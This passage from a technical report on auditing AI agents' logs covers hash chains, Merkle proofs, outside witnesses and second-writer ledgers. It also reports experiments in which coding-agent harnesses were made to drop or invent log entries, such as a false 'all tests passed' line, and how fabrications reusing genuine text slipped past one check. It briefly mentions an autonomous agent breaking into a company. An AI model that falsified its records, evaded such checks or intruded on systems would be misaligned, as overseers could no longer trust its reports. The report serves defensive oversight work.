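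One approval can cover several actions and still be tied to the details of each. Zhao warns that approving every action individually may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes, and prefers grants for limited batches. An operator could approve 20 refunds at once, provided the grant listed each sum and payee.

### One exception is enough

A single authenticated email contradicts the March claim, whatever happened to the other records. To contradict the retailer's claim, an auditor needs one refund above €50 and good evidence that no approval came before it. The auditor may have both even if half the log is missing.

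A verdict of "supported" requires far more from the log. Suppose that 36,000 of the constructed retailer's 360,000 refunds exceed €50. The auditor has to match each of them to an earlier approval, and a single lost approval record prevents that verdict. The auditor also has to rule out refunds that are missing from the log, like the unlogged email in Zhao's fifth state. Even the 324,000 smaller refunds each need an entry with the amount, because otherwise the auditor can't show that they fall outside the claim.

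Zhao leaves out sampling, which professional auditors use when they can't check everything. If an auditor drew 300 of the 36,000 large refunds at random and found that all had approval, the auditor could reasonably conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the large refunds, or some 360, lacked it. A sample can therefore support a claim that at least 99% of large refunds had approval, but not that every one did. Companies that want a verdict of "supported" at a reasonable price might do better with the more modest claim.

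### What no field can settle

Many rules depend on meaning, such as Nian and colleagues' example of a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer. The log may contain every word the agent sent, but someone still has to judge whether a street name and a date of birth identify the person. It is an open question which rules of this kind a program could decide and how complex the log would have to become.

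Rules about purpose are similar. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) describes an audit in which the auditor considers every course of behaviour that could have produced the log. If all of them fit the permitted purpose, the auditor can conclude that the organisation or person under audit behaved as though it were obeying the rule, but cannot be certain that it obeyed. A refund agent that looked up an address might have needed it for the refund and then also used it for something else. A fuller log leaves fewer possible explanations, but even a complete one doesn't reveal a purpose directly.

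The log also can't show what an approver understood. *OAuth Authorization Evidence* (2026), another draft, proposes a signed record of the text on the user's screen and the user's response. This would show whether Operator A had the chance to see the €84. An approval two seconds after a long text appeared would suggest that the operator hadn't read it, but the operator might have recognised a familiar case. The AI Act requires companies to enable the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of automation bias. As Zhao points out, a log of confirmations is evidence of neither.

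Legal liability is a separate judgement too. A finding that tx-23 violated P-7 doesn't determine whether the firm broke the law, or whether Alvarez, the firm or the agent's developer should pay for any harm. The firm's policy may be stricter or more lenient than the law.

### The fields an auditor needs

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists much the same log contents as these arguments imply. The list includes the instruction behind each call, the state of the delegation chain at the time of the call, and links showing which earlier steps a result depended on. The links take the most resources to record and search at scale. Because a log with all of this would attract thieves, the paper also recommends encrypting selected fields and limiting access by purpose.

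Existing minimum lists can omit information an auditor needs. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires seven items, including the agent's identity, the tool, the requested action and the decision. Zhao notes that the list omits the arguments passed to the tool. A retailer could therefore comply with the draft without logging the sums it refunded, and an auditor could not then determine whether the retailer's rule about refunds above €50 had been followed.

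The last column below is a judgement based on the operator's task of deciding what needs action now. "Never" marks fields an operator would have no reason to request for that task.

| Field | What it lets the auditor establish | Would an operator ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier, and a correlation identifier that other systems also log | Which entries in different logs concern the same action | Yes |
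| Tool, and the arguments that determine its effect, such as sum and payee | What the agent did, and whether a rule applied | Yes |
| Result, time and attempt number | Whether and when the action took effect | Yes |
| Blocked, held and retried calls | Whether the agent got around a rule | Yes |
| Instruction behind the call, and the earlier steps it relied on | Why the agent acted | Sometimes, after an error |
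| Agent and model versions | Which system acted | Sometimes, after an update |
| Chain of delegation at the time of the call | Who was responsible | Sometimes, with several agents |
| Approver, time of approval, and whether a person or software gave it | Whether a person approved the action in advance | Sometimes, at a shift change |
| Grant identifier, and the exact arguments the grant covers | Whether the approval was for this action | **Never** |
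| Text on the approver's screen | What the approver had the chance to know | **Never** |
| Version of the policy in force | Which rule to apply | **Never** |
| Markers for the start and end of each phase | Whether a missing approval is a gap in the log | **Never** |
| Writer of each record | Whether the evidence comes from the party under audit | **Never** |
| Period that each log covers, with known gaps | Whether a missing entry counts as evidence | **Never** |
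| Hash of each payload | Whether a surviving copy is genuine | **Never** |
| Hash link or signature on each entry | Whether anyone has changed the log | **Never** |

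## How can a reader tell that the log has been changed?

The hashes at the bottom of that table come from a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, but that may change. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), an introduction to tamper-evident logs for programmers, points out that an older function, SHA-1, was a reasonable choice in 1995 but failed in 2017, when researchers produced two inputs with the same fingerprint. A company that keeps logs for many years may have to seal them again with a newer function.

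Fingerprints depend on exact bytes, so if one program writes a refund as "84.0" and another writes the same refund as "84.00", the fingerprints differ even though nobody has tampered with the log. Log formats for agents therefore have to specify details such as the order of fields and how numbers are written. Sharif relies on a standard that does this for JSON, a common text format for data. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a binary format instead, to avoid JSON's ambiguities.

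### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, the harness computes each entry's fingerprint from the content of the entry together with the previous fingerprint:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1), entry_i)`

H is the hash function, and h_0 is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. In another constructed run, R-0977, a faulty rule approves a refund of €120 without involving a person. A manager later edits the second entry to name Operator A as the approver. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters.

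| Entry | Content | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness holds a refund of €120 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Approval, source "config" (edited to "Operator A") | b09d | 41f7 |
| 3 | Refund paid | e358 | 9a22 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 41f7 for the second entry, but the log still contains b09d. If the manager replaced b09d with 41f7, the third entry would no longer match, because the harness computed e358 from b09d. To hide the edit, the manager would have to replace the fingerprint of every later entry as well.

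Deleting, inserting or reordering entries breaks the chain in a similar way. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a small open-source logging library with 2,000 random changes (500 each of edits, deletions, insertions and swaps), and the check flagged all of them. As Nakrani notes, this follows from the design, so the test mainly shows that the code works. Checking 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds. At that speed, checking the constructed retailer's 18 million entries would take under four minutes, although large payloads would take longer.

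Deletions at the end of the chain can go undetected. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, includes a short test of its own log. The check detected edited entries and forged signatures but missed the deletion of the last entries, because nothing specified how long the chain should be. Nakrani explains that deletions show up because the next entry no longer fits, but this doesn't apply when the last entries are deleted, since no entry follows them.

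A more serious problem is that the manager may control the whole log. The manager can then use a short program to recompute 41f7 and 9a22 and write both into the log, which leaves a chain with no mismatch. Nakrani acknowledges this, as does Kodathala (2026) in *aiAuthZ*, which describes a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls. The auditor can detect the rebuilt chain only if somebody outside the manager's control has kept the original e358.

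### Signatures, checkpoints and witnesses

A digital signature protects an auditor against outsiders who tamper with the log, but not against the company under audit. The signer computes the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder without the secret key can't sign a rebuilt chain, but the company can, because it has the key. Signatures do make it harder for a company to disown a version of the log that it has signed. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, its only excuse for signing two conflicting versions would be that somebody had broken into its systems.

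The auditor needs a checkpoint, a fingerprint of the whole log at one moment, held by a party that the company doesn't control (a witness). For the three entries above, the checkpoint would be "3 entries, e358", from which the witness learns nothing about the customers. A rebuilt chain would end in 9a22, and a chain without its last entry would have only two entries, so neither would match. Since each fingerprint depends on all the earlier ones, a single checkpoint covers everything logged up to that moment.

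Entries written since the last checkpoint have no such protection. The constructed retailer logs 100,000 entries a day, so with hourly checkpoints up to about 4,170 entries are unprotected at any time. The company could rewrite them before the next checkpoint without leaving a trace. A checkpoint after every 100 entries would shorten the interval to about 86 seconds. The company could also delay a checkpoint while it decides what to do about an embarrassing refund, so somebody has to watch for late checkpoints. Frequent checkpoints also limit what an intruder can rewrite, but *Agent Flight Recorder* warns that they protect only the history from before the break-in. An intruder who controls the machine can still write false new entries.

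Many designs use a time-stamping authority as the witness. It receives a fingerprint, adds the time and signs both. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that obtains such a stamp for each complete agent session. *Mandato* (2026), a design that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, aims to use authorities that the EU recognises as qualified. EU law would then presume that the checkpoints are intact, which could matter to a company that expects to defend its log in court.

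If the authority stamps whatever it receives, though, the company could keep two versions of the log, get both stamped and later show the auditor the more convenient one. Engineers call this a fork. To rule it out, a witness has to keep a single sequence of checkpoints for each company and confirm that every new version of the log continues the previous one. With a plain hash chain, the witness would have to process every entry added since the last checkpoint to confirm this.

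### Proving one entry without showing the rest

A Merkle tree makes this check much cheaper. The harness first computes a fingerprint for each entry, then a fingerprint for each pair of fingerprints, and continues until only one is left, called the root. For four entries, the tree looks like this:

```
               root = H(P, Q)
              /              \
      P = H(a, b)          Q = H(c, d)
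       /       \            /       \
 a = H(1)   b = H(2)  c = H(3)   d = H(4)
```

The company can use an inclusion proof to show that entry 3 belongs to the log. It sends the auditor the entry and two fingerprints, d and P. The auditor computes c from the entry, Q from c and d, and the root from P and Q, then compares the result with the root that the witness holds. The auditor hasn't seen entries 1, 2 and 4, but the company can't substitute a different entry 3 without changing the root.

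Doubling the size of the log adds only one fingerprint to an inclusion proof. The constructed retailer's log has 18 million entries, fewer than 2^25 (about 33.6 million), so a proof needs at most 25 fingerprints, or 800 bytes. With a plain chain, the auditor would need a fingerprint for every later entry, on average 9 million fingerprints or 288 MB. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) built a log of this kind and filled it with 80 million events by replaying a smaller set from their department's servers 20 times. A proof for one randomly chosen event took about 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain. A log of that size needs at most 27 fingerprints per proof, but their proofs are larger than the fingerprints alone, partly because each point in the tree also carries data for searches.

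A consistency proof shows that a newer log begins with the whole of an older one. If the witness received P when the log contained only entries 1 and 2, the company now sends Q. The witness computes H(P, Q) and checks that it equals the new root. Logs of less convenient lengths need a few more fingerprints. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* gives an example in which a log grows from 7 to 13 entries and the proof needs six fingerprints. In Crosby and Wallach's tests, consistency proofs took 1,200 to 2,500 bytes, even for versions two million events apart. A witness could therefore check the retailer's log every hour using a few kilobytes each time, without seeing any entries. The auditor has to get the checkpoint directly from the witness, because a company with a forked log could otherwise supply the root of the wrong branch.

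Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity, has used this method since 2013. According to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same design to agents' actions, it protects billions of certificates. Browsers such as Chrome require evidence that a certificate has been logged, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Website owners have a reason to keep checking, but hardly anyone would check a retailer's refund log unprompted. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log nobody examines is not tamper-evident, so a company that adopts the method also has to arrange for somebody to run the checks.

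### Selective disclosure

Because proofs are so small, an auditor can examine one refund without receiving other customers' data. For the approval in run R-0412, the retailer would hand over the entry, its inclusion proof and a key that decrypts the payload. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives every payload its own key, derived from a shared key for each batch of entries. An auditor who investigates three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and can't work out the others. This protection depends on cooperation, because a court order for the shared key to a batch of 100 entries would open all 100 payloads.

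An inclusion proof shows that an entry is genuine, but not that the company has handed over every entry the auditor asked for. Crosby and Wallach solve this for questions the designers anticipated. Each point in the tree also stores a summary of the entries beneath it, such as the largest refund, and the fingerprints cover these summaries. If an auditor asks for every refund above €50, the company may leave out a branch only if its largest refund is €50 or less, and the auditor can check that figure. For the constructed retailer's 36,000 large refunds, the proof would take at most about 900,000 fingerprints, or 29 MB, compared with 108 GB for the whole log.

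The method works only if the amounts in the entries are correct, and the designers have to choose the summaries before the log begins. An auditor with a question the designers didn't expect, such as one about refunds that involved a photograph, would still have to read the entries or trust the company's search.

### Erasing a payload without breaking the log

If a hashed entry included a customer's photograph, erasing the photograph would break the chain. This is another reason to store payloads separately and leave only a fingerprint in the entry. If the company also encrypts each payload, it can erase one by destroying its key, which makes copies in old backups unreadable too. The entry stays the same, so every check still passes. Kodathala's gateway similarly clears the encrypted payloads but leaves the log's rows in place.

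In *Agent Flight Recorder*, deleting one payload's key is not enough to erase the payload, because the software can derive the key again from the batch key. The paper therefore requires the company to destroy or replace the batch key. But by the paper's formula, the master secret could regenerate the batch key, so the company would also have to get rid of the master secret and re-encrypt every payload it wanted to keep. A separate random key for each customer would be simpler, since destroying it would erase all of that customer's payloads and no one else's.

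Fingerprints can also reveal data they are supposed to conceal if, unlike a photograph, the data has few possible values. There are only 50,000 possible refunds from €0.01 to €500.00, so anyone with the log could compute the fingerprint of each amount and look for a match. This would take about a second at 22 microseconds per amount, which is the time Nakrani's library needs to log an event, including the hash.

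To prevent such guessing, the harness should combine the amount with a long, secret random value before hashing it. An auditor who receives both can confirm the amount, and once the company has destroyed the random value, nobody can test guesses. Order numbers, postcodes and dates of birth need the same treatment. *Mandato* logs fingerprints in place of sensitive values, and the company can disclose the values later if an auditor needs them. The open-source package *halo-record* also hashes the arguments of tool calls, but its project page doesn't mention adding a random value, so a company should check whether it does before using the package for refund amounts.

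Even with these precautions, the customer number and the time of each action may remain in the entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* does not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, because that depends partly on whether the remaining data still identify a person.

Companies may also want to delete whole entries once the retention period ends. Crosby and Wallach's summaries allow this under a rule agreed in advance, such as keeping every refund above €50. The company removes the other branches but keeps their top fingerprints and summaries, which prove that the branches contained no refund above €50. In a test on four million events, Crosby and Wallach kept only those from one server and could remove 98% of the events and 95% of the tree. Deletion makes some proofs for old checkpoints impossible, so auditors who rely on those checkpoints have to finish their checks first.

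### What current systems do

Developers have adopted these techniques quickly. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), an internet draft, lists several parallel proposals and states that neither chaining nor signing agents' records is new. *Agent Flight Recorder* provides the most detailed measurements. Its system combines a hash chain with a Merkle tree for each batch of 100 entries and stores a 32-byte fingerprint of every batch on a public blockchain. Its developers simulated an agent with 10,000 actions, tampered with the log at ten positions and turned on one layer of protection at a time.

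| Tampering detected | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last entry, a weakness that also appeared in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. Merkle trees caught these changes because the software had already stored the fingerprints of the finished batch. That result assumes that the attacker leaves the stored fingerprints alone, but an owner rebuilding the whole log would change them too. The check detected a fork only in the last column, which is also the only one that involves evidence outside the company.

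A typical entry took 48 microseconds to write, compared with 20 for a plain log, and grew from 272 to 512 bytes. Closing a batch took much longer, about 30 milliseconds, but a production system could do most of this work in the background. Both delays are small next to a model call that takes seconds. However, the evidence from real agents is limited to 38 actions from five coding tasks, which the developers used only to measure speed and size.

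halo-record is simpler and already available for other companies to use. It writes each action as one line in a hash-chained file and can send a witness the number of lines and the latest fingerprint. The witness is optional, and a company that runs its own proves nothing to its customers. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, plans to fund it by selling a hosted witness service. In Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, he describes its users as mostly engineers and security researchers who are trying it out.

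An outside witness can show that nobody has removed an entry covered by a checkpoint, but not that the package logged every action or logged it truthfully. The project page also claims that a witness can prove completeness, which is true only in this narrow sense.

### A blockchain or an ordinary witness

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so that no single party can easily rewrite it. It suits organisations that never agreed on a witness. If one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent and the result causes harm, each company may distrust a witness the other chose. According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, a public blockchain was the only one of the five options it compared that doesn't require the parties to agree on a witness in advance.

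Recording checkpoints on a blockchain need not be expensive. At the prices *Agent Flight Recorder* assumes, hourly checkpoints over the constructed retailer's 180 days would cost about $30,000 on the main Ethereum blockchain, but only $10 on a cheaper network built on top of it. A checkpoint for every 100 entries would cost about $1.2 million on the main blockchain and $413 on the cheaper network. Fees fluctuate, and many of the cheaper networks depend on a single operator to order transactions, though users can usually get around that operator if it refuses their transactions.

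The stronger argument against using a blockchain is that it leaves much of the work undone. The auditor still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the company, and the company still has to supply the entries, proofs and keys. If the company loses the payloads, the blockchain proves only that a log once existed. Somebody also has to watch for missing checkpoints.

The retailer in the example has an appointed auditor, so an ordinary witness is the better choice. The auditor could receive the hourly checkpoints directly, and a time-stamping authority could serve as a second witness in case the retailer later changes auditors. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that such witnesses may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor, but it did not test any of them against its own system.

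### Working with entries that nobody can edit

A sealed log gives operators some protection. If the manager in run R-0977 claims that Operator A approved the €120 refund, the original entry and a checkpoint show otherwise. An intruder also can't secretly remove the steps that operators need to understand an incident. But sealing a log doesn't prevent entries from being lost, and a checkpoint can only reveal the loss, not restore the entries. Kuan told Help Net Security that after an autonomous agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, only some of the agent's logs were retrievable.

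In daily work, operators may benefit more from the well-defined fields that these systems introduce. In one of *Agent Flight Recorder*'s simulated incidents, a text search for a policy check returned 79 matches, but only one was relevant. A search by field returned only the right entry, and worked equally well on a version of the log without a hash chain.

Operators can no longer correct an entry in place. If the payment service confirms at 11:30 that the first payment attempt in run R-0412 succeeded after all, an operator can't change the logged "no answer" to "paid". Instead, the operator adds a new entry with the old entry's identifier, the new information, its source and the operator's name. An auditor can then see that at 10:05 nobody knew about the double payment, and can take that into account when judging the operator's response. The software behind the operators' screen has to apply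 such corrections automatically, or the next shift will act on the outdated entry.

A chain also puts all entries in a single order, even when an agent makes several tool calls at once. For those calls, the order shows the sequence in which the harness logged the results, not which call caused which. *Agent Flight Recorder* marks simultaneous calls as a group, and an operator's screen should show the grouped calls side by side.

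Some mistakes are too harmful to leave readable in the log, such as a password that an agent has copied into a tool call. Adding a correction entry doesn't help, because the original entry still contains the password. Designers should encrypt all free text and tool arguments from the start, so that the company can destroy the key when something has to be erased.

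## How can a reader tell that an action was never logged?

A seal protects only the entries that a harness has written, so it can't reveal an action the harness never logged. In State E, the last state in Zhao's email case, the firm hands over a signed, hash-chained log that passes every check. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four from the agent's account.

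The auditor can't yet tell what went wrong. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that the harness doesn't log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorisation server holds no grant for the email, so if the agent sent it, the agent violated the firm's policy. Zhao's verdict on this email is "undecidable" until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected to it, shows who sent it. If only the agent could use the account, the auditor would already know that the agent sent the email.

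### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that no auditor can close this kind of gap by studying the agent's log more carefully. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month:

1. The agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. The log lists a and b, and the firm's claim that every email had a grant is true.
2. The agent sends a and b, and also email c, which has no grant. The harness doesn't log c. The log again lists a and b, but the claim is false.

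An auditor who has only the log sees the same entries whether or not c went out, so any fixed decision rule returns the same verdict in both cases. The only verdict that avoids error in both cases is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if c went out and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't.

The seals pass verification in both histories, so they don't affect the argument. The signatures and the hash chain cover only a and b, and so does any checkpoint given to an outside witness, because the witness received the fingerprint of a log that never contained c.

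An auditor can therefore never reach "supported" if a violating action could always have happened without changing any record outside the company's control. Nor can an auditor reach "supported" for approvals that only the company has logged, such as Operator A's in run R-0412. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints over the company's own entries can't replace the missing outside record.

These are minimum conditions. A mail gateway meets the first only if the agent has no other way to send email. Zhao borrows a method from financial auditors, who have long faced the same problem. They start from outside evidence, such as confirmations from third parties, and trace it into the company's books. Outside evidence also provides the total number of actions that took place, which is missing from Nian and colleagues' action coverage rate. In state E that total is four, so coverage is 0.75 if the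 agent sent all four emails.

The proof assumes that a company's records may omit actions but never contain invented ones. A faulty or dishonest harness could do both.

### What ordinary harnesses leave out

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested working software for omissions and inventions. They ran five open-source coding harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreate failures from production incidents with synthetic data, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for at most seven minutes per attempt, which gave 140 runs. They repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, then did 84 runs on three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5.

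They also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including these five, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None keeps a tamper-evident log that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep a lasting audit log that still depends on trust in that software, and the other thirteen keep no lasting audit log. They rated the log of each session separately. Fourteen frameworks either keep no durable session log or rewrite or delete it in normal operation, while the other two only add to it. None of the sixteen has a second writer, meaning a system outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same actions.

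Language models did this scoring and had to cite a file and line for every score. A model from a second vendor also found no framework that met the standard. People rechecked scores only in other parts of the audit, where they agreed with the model on 26 of 33, slightly below the researchers' minimum of 80%. Claude Code is not among the sixteen because its source code isn't public. The result describes the frameworks as published, and a company using one can add its own outside log.

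Entries were missing even when nobody had tampered with anything. SWE-agent's log lacked at least one tool call in 19 of the 28 GPT-5.5 runs. Of the 412 tool calls the model requested, 37 (9%) were missing. Of those, 21 were missing because SWE-agent rejects replies that contain several tool calls, and 14 because it rejects calls with an argument it doesn't accept. It reports the rejection to the model but logs neither the call nor the rejection. An auditor would want both, because a rejected call can show that an agent attempted something it wasn't allowed to do.

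Of the 365 unaltered logs from the three sets of runs, 33 had a gap or a mislabelled entry that could mislead a reader. SWE-agent wrote 31 of them and aider wrote the other two, so the problem depends heavily on the harness.

### What seals and readers missed

The researchers also made aider falsify its own log in 28 runs. In 14 it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a statement, which the model had never produced, that all tests had passed. A hash chain over the log verified in all 28 runs because it was computed from whatever aider wrote.

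A careful reader might still notice that something is wrong. Dai and colleagues tested this by giving logs to three language models and 33 people. With each log, the readers received two files that the harness hadn't written: the output of the failing test before the run, and the final changes to the code. For the questions about tampering, the researchers omitted, rewrote or fabricated an entry in copies of 115 logs after the runs had ended.

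| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault in the code | 91% | 74% | 81% | 79% (11 of 14 runs) |
| Named the fault from the final code alone | 17% | 14% | 3% | Not tested |
| Flagged an altered log | 49% | 85% | 49% | 37% |
| Flagged an unaltered log | 5% | 42% | 20% | 10% |

Three models graded the answers about faults, and the table gives their majority verdict. One of the graders, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was also among the models graded. The scores depend on the grader, and the strictest gave Claude 72%, DeepSeek 59% and Gemini 49%. But under every grader, having the log rather than only the final code made a large difference.

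The readers were much less useful as detectors of tampering. Gemini flagged most of the altered logs, but also two in five of the genuine ones. Claude raised the fewest false alarms, flagging 5% of genuine logs, but missed half of the alterations. Even that false alarm rate would be a burden in practice, because if one log in a hundred had been altered, about nine in ten of Claude's alarms would be false.

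Omissions were harder to notice than fabrications. Claude flagged 39% of the logs with an omission and 66% of those with a fabrication. DeepSeek flagged 22% and 80%, and people flagged 35% and 46%.

Claude's answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked what had happened in the 14 runs with an invented statement, Claude quoted the statement as the agent's own report every time. When they asked directly whether the log was a faithful account, it objected to the statement in all 14. An alert reader could notice that the log contained no output from the supposed tests, but a missing reply leaves no such clue. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with an omission unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones, a difference too small to show that it could tell them apart. DeepSeek objected to 8 of the 14 logs with an omission and 11 of 14 honest ones.

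The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote excerpts to support their answers and state whether each excerpt rested on more than the agent's own words. A program then checked who had written the quoted text. Claude said that 87% of its excerpts did rest on more, and the program confirmed 69%. For Gemini the figures were 96% and 41%, and for DeepSeek 94% and 48%. The confirmed excerpts include tool output that the harness had recorded itself. Only 16% to 22% of the excerpts came from text that the harness hadn't written.

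People relied more on outside evidence than the models did, and 56% of their excerpts came from the final code changes. The comparison is rough, because five people read 14 runs and cited evidence only for the fault, while the models also cited evidence for each step.

In these tests, Claude Sonnet 5 read runs that it had driven itself, which might have helped it. On the GPT-5.5 runs, it still named the fault in 88% of cases, but it overrated its evidence by 30 percentage points instead of 18. The harness's log is therefore very useful to an operator who wants to repair a fault, but an auditor who has to prove what happened can't rely on it as much, even when the diagnosis is right.

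### A ledger outside the harness

Any harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, and Dai and colleagues record both separately from the harness's own log. A proxy (a program that passes traffic on) logs every request from the harness to the model and every reply. The harness's sandbox logs every process that starts and every file that changes. Both write to a ledger, an append-only log kept outside the harness, with its own hash chain and timestamps from an outside source. Another small program copies the harness's log as the harness writes it, so that later edits can also be detected.

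Software then splits the harness's log into units, each of which is one model reply, one set of tool arguments or one tool output. It compares them with the ledger in both directions:

- The query looks for units in the ledger that are missing from the log, which are omissions.
- The reverse check looks for units in the log that have no counterpart in the ledger, which are fabrications or rewrites.

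The mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, plus a rule of 15 to 26 lines for each log format. The reverse check also needs a short list of exemptions for text that always changes form between harness and model, such as an output that the harness shortens before sending it.

| Test | Falsified logs reported | Genuine logs flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that aider falsified during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
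| Altered logs from the Claude runs, on which the researchers wrote the rules | 98 of 115 | Not counted, because the check could compare each copy with its original |
| Altered logs from the DeepSeek runs, new to the rules | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named in advance |
| Altered logs from the GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules and exemptions fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
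| The same test on cline and opencode, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 64 of 66 result is the most convincing, because the researchers committed the rules and exemptions before the first run. The checks reported all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The query also correctly reported SWE-agent's missing tool calls in 15 of the 84 genuine logs. The reverse check flagged all 199 genuine logs that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different task, so the absence of false alarms isn't due to rules too lax to find anything.

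The DeepSeek runs give less certain evidence about false alarms, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading these logs. In these runs, the checks reported 38 of 43 fabrications, all 28 rewrites and 43 of 44 omissions. The last row of the table also needs caution. The script fixed in advance found only 3 of 8 omissions because it couldn't read opencode's database export properly. The total of 52 counts all 8, which the researchers found after correcting how the script decoded the export.

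They also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger and asked it to add fabrications that would escape the reverse check. The check caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed the other 35, which reused genuine text from the log, because it tested only whether the ledger contained the text. A stricter version, which lets each ledger unit account for only one unit in the log, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 genuine cline logs that the original check had accepted.

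A harness can also give the model the same false information that it logs. In 11 runs, the researchers made mini-swe-agent change a failed test to a pass before the result reached either the model or the log. The model side of the ledger then contained the same false result as the log, so comparing the texts would reveal no conflict. But the sandbox had logged the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. A check of exit codes flagged all 11 runs and none of 14 honest ones.

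This experiment also showed that a ledger can mislead someone who only reads it. In two of the runs with false results, the fault was still there at the end. Claude reported this correctly from the log alone, but when it also had the ledger, it called the fault fixed in both runs. Across the 140 Claude runs, adding the ledger changed the share of faults that each model named by no more than about two percentage points. It raised the share of excerpts from text outside the harness's control by 12 points for Claude and 5 for the other two. Most of the ledger's value therefore came from the mechanical comparison.

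These results come from short programming tasks, and the researchers devised the falsifications themselves. Agents that run for days, or that mostly deal with remote services, may produce kinds of mismatch that no existing rule covers. The method needs a new rule for each log format, and perhaps another when a developer changes the format. Its overhead seems modest. The proxy added about a millisecond to a model call, and the second writer's data took up 2.78 times the space of the logs it checked, or 1.08 times without repeated copies.

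### Where a second writer can sit

The best place for a second writer depends on the claim being checked. One at the payment service can show how much money went out, but not that the agent wrongly refused a refund, because a refusal produces no payment.

| Position | What it records | What it misses | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | Requests to the model and its replies, including tool results that the harness sends back | The last tool result of a run, which never goes back to the model, and anything the tools did without reporting it | The company, though the model's provider may keep its own copy |
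| Operating system or sandbox | Processes, file changes and network connections | What a remote service did with a request | Whoever runs the machine |
| Payment service | Sums, payees and times | Approvals, reasons and requests that never arrived | Often an outside company |
| Mail server | Senders' accounts, recipients, attachments and delivery times | Approvals, the person or program behind a shared account, and email sent by another route | The company's IT department or an outside provider |

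Two systems record at the level of the operating system, so developers don't have to change the harness. *AgentSight* (Zheng, 2025) uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system, to capture both the encrypted traffic with the model and the agent's effects on the machine. It slows the agent by less than 3%. Dai and colleagues consider *AgentSight* the closest predecessor of their own system, but it doesn't compare its records with the harness's log. *AgentLoupe* (2026) adds a label when the agent sends a prompt, and the label follows the files and other resources that the agent then uses. This could help an auditor trace an unlogged file change to the prompt behind it.

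*HANSARD* (2026) places witnesses at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to memory and delegation. Each witness numbers the events on its channel, so a reader who sees 41 followed by 43 can tell that an event is missing. Numbers from the harness would offer less protection, because a harness that failed to log an action could also fail to number it, leaving no gap. *HANSARD* stores the witnesses' signing keys in protected hardware, out of the agent's reach. But an action on a channel without a witness gets no number, so its absence leaves no gap.

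The second writer also has to be outside the control of the party under audit. Dai and colleagues assume that the company running the harness and the ledger is honest, because a company that controlled both could make their records match even when they were false. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they checked this assumption against the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the later runs on cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. They collected the GPT-5.5 copies within a day, so an auditor who arrives months later would need to confirm that the provider still has them.

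The harness must also be unable to bypass the second writer. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the proxy was the harness's only route to the network, and no connection by another route succeeded. The constructed retailer would need a similar restriction, with one payment account for refunds and no other credentials available to the agent.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request write the outside record. The service signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public append-only log. Neither the agent nor the company that hosts it has the signing key, so they can't forge a receipt. The receipt contains the type of action, the time and the result, but only fingerprints of the input and output, so an auditor would still need the original request to learn, for example, the amount of a refund.

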